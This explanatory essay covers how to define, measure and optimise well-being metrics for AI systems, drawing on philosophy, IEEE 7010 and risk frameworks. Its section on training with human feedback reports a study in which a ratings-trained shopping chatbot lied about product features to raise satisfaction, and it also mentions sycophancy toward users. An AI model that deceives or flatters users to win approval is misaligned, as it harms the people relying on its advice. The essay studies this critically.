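# Choosing well-being metrics for AI systems: stating the intended benefit, measuring it and optimising for it

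## What well-being is and what can be measured of it

A well-being metric for an AI system is a procedure that turns observations of the system or its users into a number meant to show whether the system improves the users' lives. Developers can compute such numbers for chat assistants, recommendation feeds, tutoring programs and decision tools, but reasonable metrics give conflicting results. Suppose someone asks a chat assistant to write a delicate message to a partner. The reply is fluent, and the user gives it a thumbs-up and sends it unchanged. A month later, they wish they had written the message themselves. A metric based on the thumbs-up would count this exchange as a success, but one based on asking the user a month later would record their regret.

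Both halves of that story, the approval and the later regret, occur in real use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chat service, for exchanges that might distort a user's beliefs or in which the user handed value judgments or personal decisions over to the assistant. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, moderate and severe cases received thumbs-up at a rate above the baseline. Some users also sent messages the assistant had drafted and then regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Nobody followed the same people from the thumbs-up to the regret, so it is unknown how often one leads to the other.

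Deciding which of the two verdicts to trust takes some view of what it is for a life to go well.

### Three theories of well-being

In philosophy, well-being means how well a person's life is going for that person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* emphasises the words "good for". Giving money to charity may be morally good and good for the recipients, but whether it is good for the giver is an open question. Well-being also concerns what is good in itself, not merely useful for getting something else. Health is plausibly one part of well-being, though hardly all of it. Philosophers usually sort theories of well-being into three families, a division that Derek Parfit set out in 1984.

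Hedonism holds that well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham, its best-known modern defender, valued an experience by its intensity and duration, which suggests a natural measure: ask people how they feel at many moments and add up the answers. The standard objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that would give you any experiences you like for the rest of your life, such as writing a great novel, without your knowing that you were plugged in. Nozick thought that plugging in would be a big mistake, because people want to do things and not only experience doing them. Hedonists can reply that this conviction itself helps people get more pleasure, since those who pursue pleasure directly tend to get less of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against dismissing hedonism after only a quick look at the thought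 experiment.

Desire theories hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires are fulfilled. They owe much of their popularity to economics. Pleasure is internal and hard to compare between people, so economists turned to preferences, which choices can reveal. The most obvious measure for desire theories is therefore what people choose, such as which video they click on or which of two chatbot replies they vote for.

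Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, illustrates a problem with measuring well-being by adding up fulfilled desires. Suppose someone injects you with an addictive drug, and you then wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. The dose is neither pleasant nor painful, and you will never run short. Each morning adds another strong, satisfied desire to the total, so on a simple sum your life has improved, even though you would have preferred not to become an addict and still regret it. A feed that created a daily urge to open it, and then satisfied that urge, would also score well on this measure.

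Parfit's solution is to count only "global" preferences, those about one's life as a whole or some large part of it. This changes both the theory and what has to be measured. Plant (2020) argues in *Life satisfaction and its discontents* that theories equating well-being with satisfaction with one's life are indistinguishable from this global kind of desire theory. If that is right, a tally of a user's choices and the user's overall verdict on their life are both desire-based measures, and they can give opposite results.

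A person's lack of regret about a choice does not prove that it was the better one. Parfit imagines staying at home to read *King Lear* instead of going to a party, and never regretting it. Had he gone to the party, he might never have regretted that either. If a lack of regret proved a choice better, each evening would have been better than the other, which is impossible. The comparison should depend on how the person would have felt about both alternatives, and how strongly. A survey of contented users does not allow this comparison, because it does not measure how they would have fared without the system.

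Objective list theories hold that certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's examples of good things include knowledge, developing one's abilities and being a good parent, and his examples of bad things include being deceived and being manipulated. The natural measure is a profile with a separate entry for each item on the list. Critics object that such a theory is élitist because it implies that something can be good for people who neither enjoy it nor want it. Some defenders answer with a hybrid view, on which knowledge or friendship benefits a person only when it also brings pleasure or satisfies a desire. Others include autonomy on the list. A view about what is good for someone also does not by itself give anyone the right to impose it.

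In much of ordinary life the three families agree, because people mostly enjoy and want the things that appear on the lists. They differ over deception, which matters in practice for chat assistants. Suppose an assistant is sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with or praises a user without justification, and the user never finds out and feels fine. For a hedonist, this harms the user only if the false belief later spoils their mood. On a desire theory that counts desires about one's own life, it is bad for a user who does not want to be deceived. On an objective list theory that counts deception as bad, it is bad even for a user who does not mind being deceived. Scoring an assistant only by how its users feel therefore in effect assumes hedonism.

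### The capability approach

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen had a different objection, that the usual measures cover either what people have or how they feel, but not what they can do. The key example in Sen's lecture *Equality of What?* (1979) is a man with a physical disability who has the same goods as everyone else and, because of his jolly disposition, is no less happy. Neither a measure of resources nor a measure of happiness would show that he is worse off, even though he cannot move about. Sen argued that both leave out "a person being able to do certain basic things".

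The capability approach distinguishes functionings from capabilities. A functioning is something a person does or is, such as being well nourished. A capability is the real opportunity to achieve a functioning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* points out that someone who fasts and someone who starves may be in the same nutritional state, but only the first could eat. An assessment of well-being should reflect that difference. How well a person can turn goods into functionings depends on conversion factors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) gives the example of a bicycle, which provides more or less mobility depending on the rider's body and training, whether custom lets women ride, and the state of the roads. So a count of goods is a reliable stand-in for well-being only if everyone can convert them equally well.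 Similarly, two schools may hold identical licences for a tutoring program while only one has pupils who can read well enough to use it.

The measure that suits this approach records, dimension by dimension, what people are able to do and be. The best-known measure based on it is the Human Development Index, which Sen and the economist Mahbub ul Haq developed for the United Nations in 1990. The index gives equal weight to longevity, schooling and national income per head. Figures from the 2010 edition of the UN report show why income alone is not enough. South Africa's income per head was $9,812, compared with $4,002 in the Philippines, but its life expectancy was 52 years, compared with 72.3, and its people had slightly less schooling. The index is crude, as Sen thought from the start. It also records what people achieve rather than the range of choices they really have, which is much harder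 to observe.

Critics often object that Sen never says which capabilities count. He left that to public deliberation among the people concerned. In *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements* (2003), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum sympathises with his approach but finds this too vague, because freedoms conflict. For example, the freedom of the rich to make large campaign donations limits the equal worth of everyone else's vote. She therefore proposes ten central capabilities, including bodily health, practical reason, affiliation and play, each with a threshold that a just society must guarantee. She keeps capability, rather than functioning, as the political target, so that people remain free not to use an opportunity. That choice would matter to someone designing a health assistant. An assistant scored on whether users exercise can raise its score by nagging them. Scoring it on whether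 they could exercise when they wished removes that incentive, but somebody then has to find out what users could have done.

### Five kinds of measure

No instrument measures well-being directly. *Positive AI* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a many-sided construct that rests at least partly on conscious experience. The paper notes that researchers usually divide the field into a hedonic tradition, concerned with emotions and life satisfaction, and a eudaimonic one, named after the Greek word for a flourishing life. The available data fall into five kinds.

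| Kind of measure | What it records | Example for an AI system | View it sits closest to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life evaluation | A person's overall verdict on their life | Satisfaction with life after six months with an assistant | Global desire theory |
| Momentary feeling | Mood or emotion at a given time | A short mood question after a session on a feed | Hedonism |
| Sense of meaning or functioning | Whether life seems worthwhile, and how well the person feels they are coping | Whether a pupil feels more competent after a term of tutoring | Objective list, capability approach |
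| Objective conditions | Facts that others can check, such as health, schooling or income | Debt a year after using a financial decision tool | Objective list, capability approach |
| Behavioural traces | What people did, as the system logged it | Clicks, time spent, return visits | Simple desire theory |

The measures match the theories only loosely. A hedonist may look at income because poverty hurts, without thinking that income is part of well-being. *Flourishing Considerations for AI* (VanderWeele and Teubner, 2026) makes the same distinction. It assesses flourishing with two questions in each of six domains, and treats happiness, health, meaning, character and relationships as ends and financial security as a means to them. Behavioural traces are the only measures in the table that don't require asking anyone anything. Much of their appeal is that they are cheap to collect and available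 immediately, but we can't tell from a log of an hour's use whether the person was glad to have spent the hour that way.

### The basic terms

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a companion chatbot relieves loneliness. Loneliness is the construct, which is what the developer wants to measure, not the questions or data used to measure it. Answers to a question about how often a person feels left out are an indicator, a single measured quantity taken as a sign of one aspect of well-being. The metric is the full, defined procedure for producing a number to judge or train the system, including who answers, when, and how the answers are combined.

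If a monthly survey is too slow, the developer may count days of use instead. That count is a proxy, a quantity measured in place of the one that matters because it is cheaper or quicker to observe. Construct validity is the degree to which a metric measures the construct it is said to measure. Days of use would have very little construct validity here if people opened the app more often when they felt lonelier.

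A behaviour measure scores what the system says or does, and an outcome measure scores what changes in people's lives after they use it. For example, VanderWeele and Teubner want chatbots to send users back to friends, teachers or counsellors more often. We could count the replies that do so as a behaviour measure, but we would need an outcome measure to find out whether users then contacted a friend and were less lonely months later.

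### Evaluating with a number and training on it

Developers can use a metric to evaluate a system, by comparing scores, or they can optimise for it, by adjusting the system to raise its score. A flaw in the metric that is harmless in evaluation can be serious when developers optimise for it.

The usual example of the second is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of replies, a preference model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and the assistant is then trained to produce replies that the preference model scores highly. Developers now add other training signals, but Sharma and colleagues still describe human feedback as central. People give this feedback at the time of the interaction, and *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that systems trained this way implicitly optimise for signals of immediate approval.

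Let *U* be the benefit a user ends up with. A rating given straight after the conversation reflects E<sub>b</sub>[*U*], the benefit the user expects given their beliefs *b* at that moment. The true expected benefit is E<sub>p</sub>[*U*], where *p* is the actual probabilities. If two assistants make their users equally over-optimistic, both ratings are too high, but the better assistant still gets the higher one. This ranking is no longer reliable once assistants are trained on the ratings, because training can raise E<sub>b</sub>[*U*] either by helping the user or by making *b* more optimistic.

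Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, observed this in a simulated shop. A chatbot that could see the full product specifications advised shoppers who could not. The shoppers, played by a larger language model, then chose one of three products or bought nothing. True utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that lacked what the shopper required. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when a suitable option was available for $400 scored 0.8. As training on immediate ratings continued, satisfaction rose steadily while true utility fell, ending below zero, so on average the shoppers would have done better to buy nothing. In one exchange, the trained chatbot claimed that two products had the 8K screen resolution the shopper wanted, when neither did.

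When raters saw a simulated outcome of the purchase before giving their rating, satisfaction and true utility rose together. An online study with human participants also favoured the models trained with hindsight. The shop is a toy example in which the benefit is a simple calculation, so it cannot show how large the effect would be for an assistant that people consult about their marriages. But it does show that a rating can keep improving while the benefit it is meant to measure gets worse, even when the questionnaire and raters stay the same.

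Van der Maden and colleagues observe that well-being changes slowly while optimisation cycles are fast. A measure that takes six months to change is of little use for training a model today, so developers use clicks and ratings, which are available in time. But these are also the measures whose errors training can most easily enlarge.

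## Stating the intended benefit before choosing a measure

A developer who starts with clicks and ratings and works out later what they mean is basing the system's purpose on whatever data is available. Deciding first what the system should do for people and then looking for a way to measure it takes longer, and is harder because most stated purposes are vague. "Helping students succeed" could mean better exam marks, a place at university or an interest in chemistry, so almost any result could count as success.

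A benefit statement is a sentence or two, written before measurement, in which the developer commits to who should gain, in what respect, compared with what, by what route and by when, and to what result would count as failure. For a companion chatbot, "reduces loneliness" might become:

> Adults who live alone and use the companion for six months will feel less lonely than similar adults who get a weekly call from a volunteer, because talking to the companion gives them the confidence to contact other people. The companion has failed if its users are no less lonely than the other group, or if they see friends less often than before.

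Navigation apps show why a developer has to specify who should benefit. *Measuring the right thing* (Buijsman and Veluwenkamp, 2025) describes how the apps optimised each driver's own journey time and sent drivers down local roads to avoid highway delays. Average journey times went up and residential streets filled with traffic, but a measure of minutes saved per suggested route would have shown success throughout.

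The comparison matters because a system can be better than nothing and still worse than what people would otherwise have used, such as a textbook or a phone call. Stating the route to the benefit helps developers check whether the system works as they intended. If loneliness falls but users contact nobody new, the companion may be working in some other way, and the effect may vanish when the subscription ends. Without a failure condition, a developer can describe any result as promising.

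### Output, use and outcome

A system leads to a benefit in three stages, each of which developers can measure: output (what the system produces), use (what people do with it) and outcome (what changes in their lives). Behaviour measures cover output, and engagement measures, which record observed use such as clicks, cover part of use. Only outcome measures cover the benefit.

Suppose a financial assistant advises people with several debts to pay off the most expensive one first. Its advice is correct for 90 users in 100, but only one user in five acts on it. If people are as likely to follow bad advice as good, about 18 in 100 act on correct advice, and some of those will borrow again within the year. The output score of 90% is accurate, but it is a very poor guide to how many people end up with less debt.

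### From a concept to a metric

A benefit statement still contains words such as "lonely" or "fair" that people understand in different ways. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp propose a two-step procedure for turning such a word into a metric that a developer can defend. They distinguish a concept, a broad idea such as justice, from its conceptions, which are particular interpretations of it, such as retributive or procedural justice.

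To move from a concept to a particular conception of it, a developer first asks why the concept is valuable to have. The answer is the concept's normative function, which may differ from the function it actually serves. A company might use the word "well-being" mainly to reassure parents, while the reason for having the concept is to direct attention to what is good for the user. The developer then picks the conception that best fulfils the normative function in the setting at hand. For example, fairness may require consistent procedure in a court and equal access to treatment in a hospital.

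To turn the conception into a metric, the developer identifies what matters under that conception, breaks it down into measurable attributes, and gives each attribute a weight. Every choice needs a reason. If the conception is equitable distribution and the setting is healthcare, access to medical resources probably belongs in the metric, but the developer would need to justify including income.

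Splitting a concept in two is worthwhile when the parts serve different functions and follow a real division in the world. Any concept can be split, so being able to draw a distinction is not enough reason to use it. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp imagine "a-justice" for decision procedures whose names begin with the letters a to m and "b-justice" for the rest, which would help nobody. By contrast, distributive justice concerns who gets what, and procedural justice concerns how the decision is made. A lottery for jobs gives everyone the same chance but still seems unfair because it ignores merit, so an auditor has reason to measure both. If a procedure turned out to be just whenever it led to the right outcomes, measuring it separately would be superfluous.

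Their main example is a bank that uses an algorithm to grant or refuse loans. An auditor could compare the share of each group that gets a loan, known as demographic parity, or the false positive rate, which here is the share of each group's would-be defaulters who get a loan. Impossibility theorems show that a system can almost never do well on all the common fairness metrics at once, so reporting them all does not settle whether the algorithm is acceptable.

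Buijsman and Veluwenkamp take their conception of fairness from the philosopher John Rawls, who held that inequalities are acceptable only if they are to the greatest benefit of the worst-off. On that view, the right metric is the one that most closely tracks the finances of the worst-off group. In the simulations they cite, a loan that the borrower can't repay is by far the most costly of the four possible results for an applicant, so the auditor should compare false positive rates.

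Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans from each of two groups, and 800 in the richer group could repay but only 500 in the poorer one. If the bank approves 700 from each group to achieve demographic parity, at least 200 people in the poorer group get loans they will default on, however accurate the algorithm is. Requiring equal false positive rates doesn't force the bank to make these bad loans, but it isn't enough to protect the poorer group either. An algorithm that approved half the would-be defaulters in each group would have equal rates while making 250 bad loans to the poorer group and 100 to the richer. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp accept that Rawls cared about the absolute position of the worst-off and not about equal rates. They say that when equal rates don't give the worst-off the best position, one can maximise that position directly.

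The appropriate metric depends on the setting. In medical diagnosis, a missed disease may be the most harmful error, in which case false negatives would be the metric to compare. In car insurance, one view is that people with similar risks share the cost of bad luck. This implies that customers who pay equal premiums should have equal expected damages, whichever group they belong to.

All of this depends on which conception is chosen, and the method does not settle that choice. The loan case comes from an earlier paper by Buijsman, who, as he and Veluwenkamp concede, gives no defence of Rawls there beyond his influence on current debates. They say the function of fairness is to promote social harmony and trust, which seems too broad to favour Rawls over his rivals. Someone who thinks that fairness means equal access to credit could follow the same steps and arrive at demographic parity, though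 the two sides would at least know exactly what they disagree about. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp expect such disputes to remain difficult, and recommend that assessors state openly which conception they adopted and why. For a well-being metric, assessors would state whether they took well-being to consist of feelings, fulfilled desires or capabilities.

### The Human Impact Scorecard

One way to avoid that argument is to start from a list broad enough for most people to accept. Jenkins and Nericcio (2023), in *Evaluating Metrics for Impact Quantification*, use twelve capabilities adapted from Sen and Nussbaum, including a healthy natural environment, which they added. An assessor filling in their Human Impact Scorecard identifies the goals of the field in which the system will operate, selects the capabilities closest to those goals, and finds an established metric for each capability. Jenkins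 and Nericcio suggest finding the goals by asking what practitioners hope to contribute to society and what they praise themselves for at award ceremonies.

They try this on three lightly fictionalised cases. In one, a hospital is choosing between two programs that detect diabetic eye disease in retinal scans. Each missed case loses two QALYs (quality-adjusted life years, which count a year in poor health as less than a full year), lowers treatment success by 12% and takes six hours of extra staff time. Each false alarm takes three hours and causes no loss of health. These figures are the same for both programs, so the choice depends on how often each program makes each error, which the card doesn't include. Suppose program A misses five more cases per 1,000 scans and program B raises 50 more false alarms. Choosing A then loses 10 QALYs and saves 120 hours of staff time. Most people would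 find that an easy decision, but they couldn't make it from the card alone.

In another case, a technology firm has a model that predicts reoffending for parole boards, and must decide whether its next employee should work on data preparation or model training. Data preparation is better in every row of the card: 2.4 QALYs against 2, a 3% reduction in homelessness against 2%, and a 4% increase in employment against 3%. But the card doesn't specify whose life expectancy is counted, and a parole decision affects both the prisoner and anyone a released prisoner might harm. A developer who had to name the beneficiaries in a benefit statement would have noticed this omission.

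In the last case, a security department compares two facial recognition products, and neither is clearly better. Product A saves 2.1 QALYs, compared with 1.7 for product B, and makes people feel safer, but people rate their discomfort about privacy at 7 out of 10 for A and 3 for B. Jenkins and Nericcio call A's advantage in QALYs marginal and its harm to privacy much greater, and they leave the choice to judgement. They think a non-expert could complete a card within a few hours. That seems plausible for selecting the rows, but getting the numbers for the cells would require studies.

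### Benefits that stop at some amount of use

VanderWeele and Teubner argue that a product's effect can depend on how much people use it, which the scorecard doesn't record because it has one entry per effect for all users. They sort products into those that are beneficial or at least neutral, those that are likely to be detrimental, and those that help up to some threshold of use and do harm beyond it. Their beneficial or neutral examples include travel planning, statistical analysis and AI-assisted surgery. They consider social and relational chatbots detrimental because these may relieve loneliness for a while but reduce the time and motivation for meeting people. They want developers to discontinue most or all of these chatbots. Their reasoning is a prediction about long-term effects, and they call for studies of longer-term loneliness and relationship formation to test it.

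VanderWeele and Teubner's main example of a threshold is products that build skills. A program that lets autistic children practise conversation may help at first, but then hinder them if they use it to avoid talking to people. VanderWeele and Teubner do not say where the threshold lies, and admit that it will not always be easy to find. A developer of such a product should include an amount of use in the benefit statement, because an average over all users can look fine even when light users gain and heavy users lose.

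The category applies to the product, not the underlying model. VanderWeele and Teubner note that a statistical analysis tool and a chatbot that solves homework may use nearly identical algorithms, but the chatbot is likely to impede learning. They also ask developers to consider people who never use the product, such as teachers or software engineers whose work it replaces.

### A study-help assistant, worked through

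Suppose an assistant helps 15-year-olds with mathematics homework. Their school already hands out booklets of worked solutions, so the fair comparison is between the assistant and the booklets. "Supports learning" could be rewritten as any of three benefit statements.

| Intended benefit | Benefit statement | Metric | Result that counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher marks | After one term, pupils with the assistant score higher in the school exam than pupils with the booklet, because they practise more exam questions | Difference in average exam mark, with no assistant in the exam room | A gain of less than 3 marks in 100 |
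| Lasting understanding | Six months after losing access, pupils who had the assistant solve more unfamiliar problems than pupils who had the booklet, because they had to explain each step | Share of new problems solved without help, six months later | No difference, or a lower share than the booklet group |
| Less anxiety | In the week before the exam, pupils with the assistant are less anxious about mathematics than pupils with the booklet, because they can get unstuck at home in the evening | Score on a tested anxiety questionnaire, at the start of term and in exam week | No difference, or a difference only among pupils who were calm to begin with |

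A single design choice can move these metrics in opposite directions. If the assistant refuses to give an answer until the pupil has made an attempt, understanding may improve while anxiety rises. If it gives the answer at once, pupils may feel calmer at first but do badly in the exam. Drilling past papers could raise marks, but pupils may remember none of the material by the summer. So the developer has to choose the intended benefit before building the assistant. Trials of tutoring systems can show which of these effects occur, but they can't determine which ones the school should want.

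Buijsman and Veluwenkamp's question about function helps with that. If next year's course builds on this year's, study help is meant to leave pupils still able to do the mathematics next year, which favours lasting understanding. If marks decide who gets into university, higher marks benefit the pupil who gets them. They benefit pupils in general less, because when the number of places is fixed, a pupil who gains a place takes it from another.

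Suppose the school chooses understanding. Its attributes might be recalling a method, explaining it and applying it to a new problem, and their weights can decide which assistant scores higher. Say one assistant's pupils average 80, 50 and 40 respectively, and a rival's pupils average 60, 55 and 50. The first assistant wins by 56.7 to 55 with equal weights, but the rival wins by 53.5 to 51 with weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. A teacher could defend the unequal weights by arguing that next year's problems will be new, but would have to do so before seeing the scores.

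This composite should exclude anxiety. A pupil can understand algebra and still dread it, and the school would respond differently to dread than to confusion, so the two are worth measuring separately. The developer should also measure the stages before the outcome: whether the assistant asks for an attempt before helping (output), and whether pupils make one or keep demanding the answer (use). If the scores six months later are disappointing, the developer can use these figures to identify which stage went wrong.

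### Writing the statement down before the results

Suppose the school collects all three measures and finds that marks rose, understanding fell and anxiety did not change. A developer who had promised no particular benefit could advertise only the marks, and every number would be correct. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp compare this sort of selection to greenwashing, in which a company with a poor environmental record publishes only the figures that make it look good. Checking the published figures will not reveal the fault, because it lies in the choice of metric.

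Choosing a measure after seeing the results can also make an ineffective assistant appear beneficial. Suppose the assistant has no effect, and each measure has a 5% chance of showing an improvement by luck. A developer who named one measure in advance will report a false success 5% of the time. A developer who looks at ten independent measures and reports the best one has a 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40%, chance of reporting a false success. Real measures overlap, which usually lowers this figure, but it stays well above 5%.

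A dated benefit statement prevents both problems as long as readers can compare it with the published result. A developer can still choose an easy target at the start, so the choice of conception also needs a public defence. The statement should not stop anyone from reporting unexpected findings. It took years for people to notice that facial recognition was far less accurate for darker faces, and Buijsman and Veluwenkamp attribute such delays to looking in the wrong place. Researchers can report an unplanned finding as unplanned and then test it in a new study.

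Organisations can record the intended benefit in official templates. The best-known in the United States is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in January 2023. NIST wants decisions to deploy a system to be based on its relative risks, impacts, costs and benefits. The *Map* section of the accompanying playbook, which covers understanding a system's context, advises organisations to document the system's purpose, benefits and types of users, look for alternatives that don't use AI, and consider comparing performance with a human baseline. It also asks them to record which constructs and proxies they use, and warns that teams may choose data because it is available rather than suitable.

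That covers who gains and compared with what. For harms, NIST suggests asking who could be harmed, what could be harmed, when and how. It gives no matching list for benefits, and does not suggest specifying a result that would show the benefit had failed to appear. Jenkins and Nericcio made a related complaint that the framework offers no concrete metrics of human impact. NIST also observes that open-ended chatbots are much harder to assess than tools with a narrow task, which is a good reason to write a separate benefit statement for each main use of a general assistant. On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor for public comment, called SI Risk Management Framework 2.0 (SI stands for super intelligence).

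The international counterpart is ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), usually known by its number, 42005. It gives guidance on documenting a system's purpose, its intended and unintended uses, the people it directly affects, and its benefits and harms. It also includes a taxonomy of benefits and harms and an example template. Both documents cover AI impacts in general, unlike IEEE 7010, an engineering standard specifically about well-being. A developer of the study assistant could enter "improves learning" under benefits in either document, but would still have to add the booklet, the six months and the failing result.

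## Choosing indicators with the people affected

A developer who writes a benefit statement alone will probably miss effects that other people could have pointed out. For example, the study-help assistant may keep pupils up late, and teachers may spend their mornings correcting what it told them. IEEE 7010 is a procedure for finding such effects and choosing indicators for them. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional body that writes technical standards, published it in May 2020 and offers it free of charge (IEEE, 2020).

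In *IEEE 7010*, Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues (2020) explain the standard, which they helped write. It is a voluntary "recommended practice", which sets out what organisations should do. This makes it weaker than a full standard, which sets out what they must do, and stronger than a guide, which sets out only what they can do.

The standard defines well-being as the "continuous and sustainable physical, mental, and social flourishing" of people, communities and populations, with their economic needs met and the natural environment thriving. This is much broader than how well an individual's life goes for them. An assistant could help every pupil who uses it and still reduce well-being in this sense if the power station supplying its data centre pollutes the air.

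Indicators fall into twelve domains: affect (feelings and moods), satisfaction with life, psychological well-being, health, education, work, economy, community, culture, government, human settlements, and environment. *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (2020) illustrates how a developer gets from a domain to an indicator. After talking to users and others, the developer identifies the environment as a concern and air pollution as a specific possible effect, then measures air pollution.

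### The five activities

The first activity combines internal analysis with user and stakeholder engagement. The organisation writes down what the system is, what need it meets, who will use it (including people it isn't meant for), who else it might affect, and how likely the good and bad effects are. It then asks users and stakeholders similar questions in interviews and focus groups. A stakeholder is anyone the system affects or might affect. For a school product, Schiff and colleagues would expect the developer to talk to pupils, teachers, parents and administrators.

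In the second activity, the organisation uses what it has heard to build a dashboard of indicators. A company that chose its indicators before consulting people would mainly learn whether they liked the list. In the third activity, data planning and collection, the organisation decides whom to ask, how and how often, and gathers the data. In the fourth, it analyses the results, looks for uses and effects it didn't expect, and improves the system. The fifth is iteration, in which the organisation repeats the process with better indicators and can report what it found to the people it consulted.

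Much of this data is sensitive because it may include health records or facial expressions as well as survey answers. IEEE 7010 is not a data protection standard, so developers have to find rules for handling the data in other sources.

### Three rows of a dashboard

The organisation records each indicator's source and domain, the reason for choosing it and any adaptation. The standard includes sample indicators from established well-being surveys, but some of them describe whole countries and need changing to suit a single product.

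The table below fills in three rows for the study-help assistant. The original indicators appear in the One Nature Institute's *Assessment of Well-being indicators for Well-being Framework*, a list of survey questions and United Nations indicators for conservation projects. The reasons are invented examples of what people might say in interviews at the school.

| Original indicator | Source | Reason | Domain | Adaptation |
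|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of pupils who reach minimum proficiency in mathematics | UN Sustainable Development Goal indicator 4.1.1 | The school chose lasting understanding as the intended benefit | Education | Use each pupil's score on unfamiliar problems, six months after access ends |
| "Overall, how anxious did you feel yesterday?" | Survey question listed by the One Nature Institute | Pupils said they panic when they get stuck at home | Affect | Replace "yesterday" with "the last time you did maths homework" |
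| "How satisfied are you with your work-life balance?" | Survey question listed by the One Nature Institute | Teachers expected to spend evenings checking the assistant's explanations | Work | None |

The teachers' row would be missing if the school had consulted only the assistant's users. Writing down a reason also makes it harder to choose an indicator just because the data already exists.

Adapting the indicators makes the results harder to compare. The UN indicator allows comparison between countries, but the school can compare results from its own version only with schools that set the same problems. The reworded anxiety question is closer to what the pupils complained about, but the school can no longer compare the answers with those from surveys that use the original wording.

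### Attributing a change to the system

Organisations following the standard collect data before people use the system and continue afterwards. They also collect data from a statistically similar population, because people's lives also change for reasons unrelated to the system.

Suppose pupils with the assistant rate their anxiety at 4.0 out of 10 in September and 5.5 in exam week. That looks like harm. But pupils with the booklet of worked solutions go from 4.1 to 6.2 over the same period. The assistant's pupils therefore became less anxious than the comparison would lead us to expect, by 0.6 points:

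(5.5 − 4.0) − (6.2 − 4.1) = −0.6

This calculation assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the assistant. The assumption fails if the first group also got a new school counsellor, or if only confident pupils signed up. Havrda and Rakova (2020), in *Enhanced well-being assessment as basis for the practical implementation*, recommend borrowing methods from the evaluation of public policy, above all randomised trials. Assigning pupils at random would solve the problem of confident pupils choosing to join, but pupils could still share the assistant's explanations with friends who have the booklet. That would make the two groups more alike and hide part of the effect. Trials can also compare whole groups or regions, so the developer could randomly assign entire schools instead.

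Even then, the assistant is a small part of a pupil's life. In *Positive AI*, van der Maden and colleagues describe a teenager whose eating habits change, which might be due to the pictures in their Instagram feed, a breakup or a new fitness programme. Causes can also run in both directions, as when sleep and mental health improve each other. Schiff and colleagues accept that attribution is hard, but think the assessment should be improved rather than abandoned. That seems fair, but a comparison with similar people is much weaker evidence than a randomised one, and a developer who reports such a comparison should say that it is weaker.

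### What the standard leaves to the developer

IEEE 7010 does not specify everything an organisation should do with its results, because this depends on the product and its effects. The procedure that Schiff and colleagues describe has no rule for weighting the domains, no threshold at which a developer must change or withdraw a system, and no rule for what to do when indicators conflict.

Suppose that understanding improves by 6 points out of 100, pupils' anxiety rises by half a point, and teachers become less satisfied with their work-life balance. One school could keep the assistant and another could drop it, even if both had carried out all five activities correctly. A developer who chooses not to set weights may still do so unintentionally. If the dashboard has five education indicators and one for anxiety, a simple average gives education five-sixths of the total weight.

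This flexibility is defensible, since a threshold that suits a surgical robot would not suit a music playlist. But it limits what a buyer can conclude when a company says it followed IEEE 7010. The company should have looked for effects on people's lives, but it may have found bad ones and carried on. Developers can reduce this problem by writing their thresholds into the benefit statement before collecting any data.

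The standard also leaves the choice of indicators largely open. In *A Short Review of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE)*, Musikanski (2020), who chaired the working group, recommends its collection of indicators as "near encyclopedic", but a longer list makes choosing harder. According to van der Maden and colleagues, there is no agreed process for deciding which dimensions of well-being matter most for a given system.

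### Havrda and Rakova's extension

Havrda and Rakova wanted the assessment to cover both well-being and the ethical principles that companies and governments had adopted for AI. They took eight themes from an earlier review of these principles, including privacy, fairness and human control, and suggested metrics for most of them. For privacy, a developer might measure whether users know which personal data the system collects. For human control, the developer might measure how easy users find it to opt out of an automated decision.

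The running example is a fictional company building an assistant that suggests games, texts and online content to parents of young children. The company hopes to help disadvantaged families in particular, but worries that parents will spend less time with their children or that the children will become addicted to screens. It consults regulators, local government, nurseries, kindergartens, civil society groups and parents. The children are not on that list, although the assistant is supposed to benefit them. Small children can't fill in a questionnaire, but nursery staff could report how they behave.

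Some of these metrics cover things that a well-being survey would probably miss, but they don't measure whether anyone is better off. For example, a parent may know exactly what data the assistant collects and still read to their child less often than before.

Havrda and Rakova doubt that a single company has the expertise or the money to track such varied effects, so the second part of their proposal is for governments or non-profit organisations to build shared monitoring systems. Companies could use these voluntarily and for free, with support from trusted bodies such as the OECD or consumer organisations. Companies would at first receive the results in confidence. This might persuade more of them to take part, but the public would not learn about a harmful product unless the company chose to reveal it.

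Havrda and Rakova offer the metrics only as illustrations and did not test the system. They leave conflicts between indicators, such as safety and privacy, to future work.

### Use since 2020

In 2020, when the standard had just come out, Schiff and colleagues reported that there were no examples or case studies of its use. Documented use is still limited. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists the standard, but a listing doesn't show that anyone has applied it. In November 2021, IEEE authorised a follow-on project on applying the standard in companies. The project identifies well-recognised indicators but sets no metrics.

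Schiff and colleagues had also recommended an industry group to help put the standard into practice. IEEE's *Global Artificial Intelligence Systems (AIS) Flourishing Initiative* now has that role. It plans to offer implementation guides, recommended indicators and workshops, and aims to help schools, municipalities and civil society organisations adapt well-being measures to local conditions. Participants can join pilot projects, but IEEE's June 2026 description of the initiative included no completed pilots.

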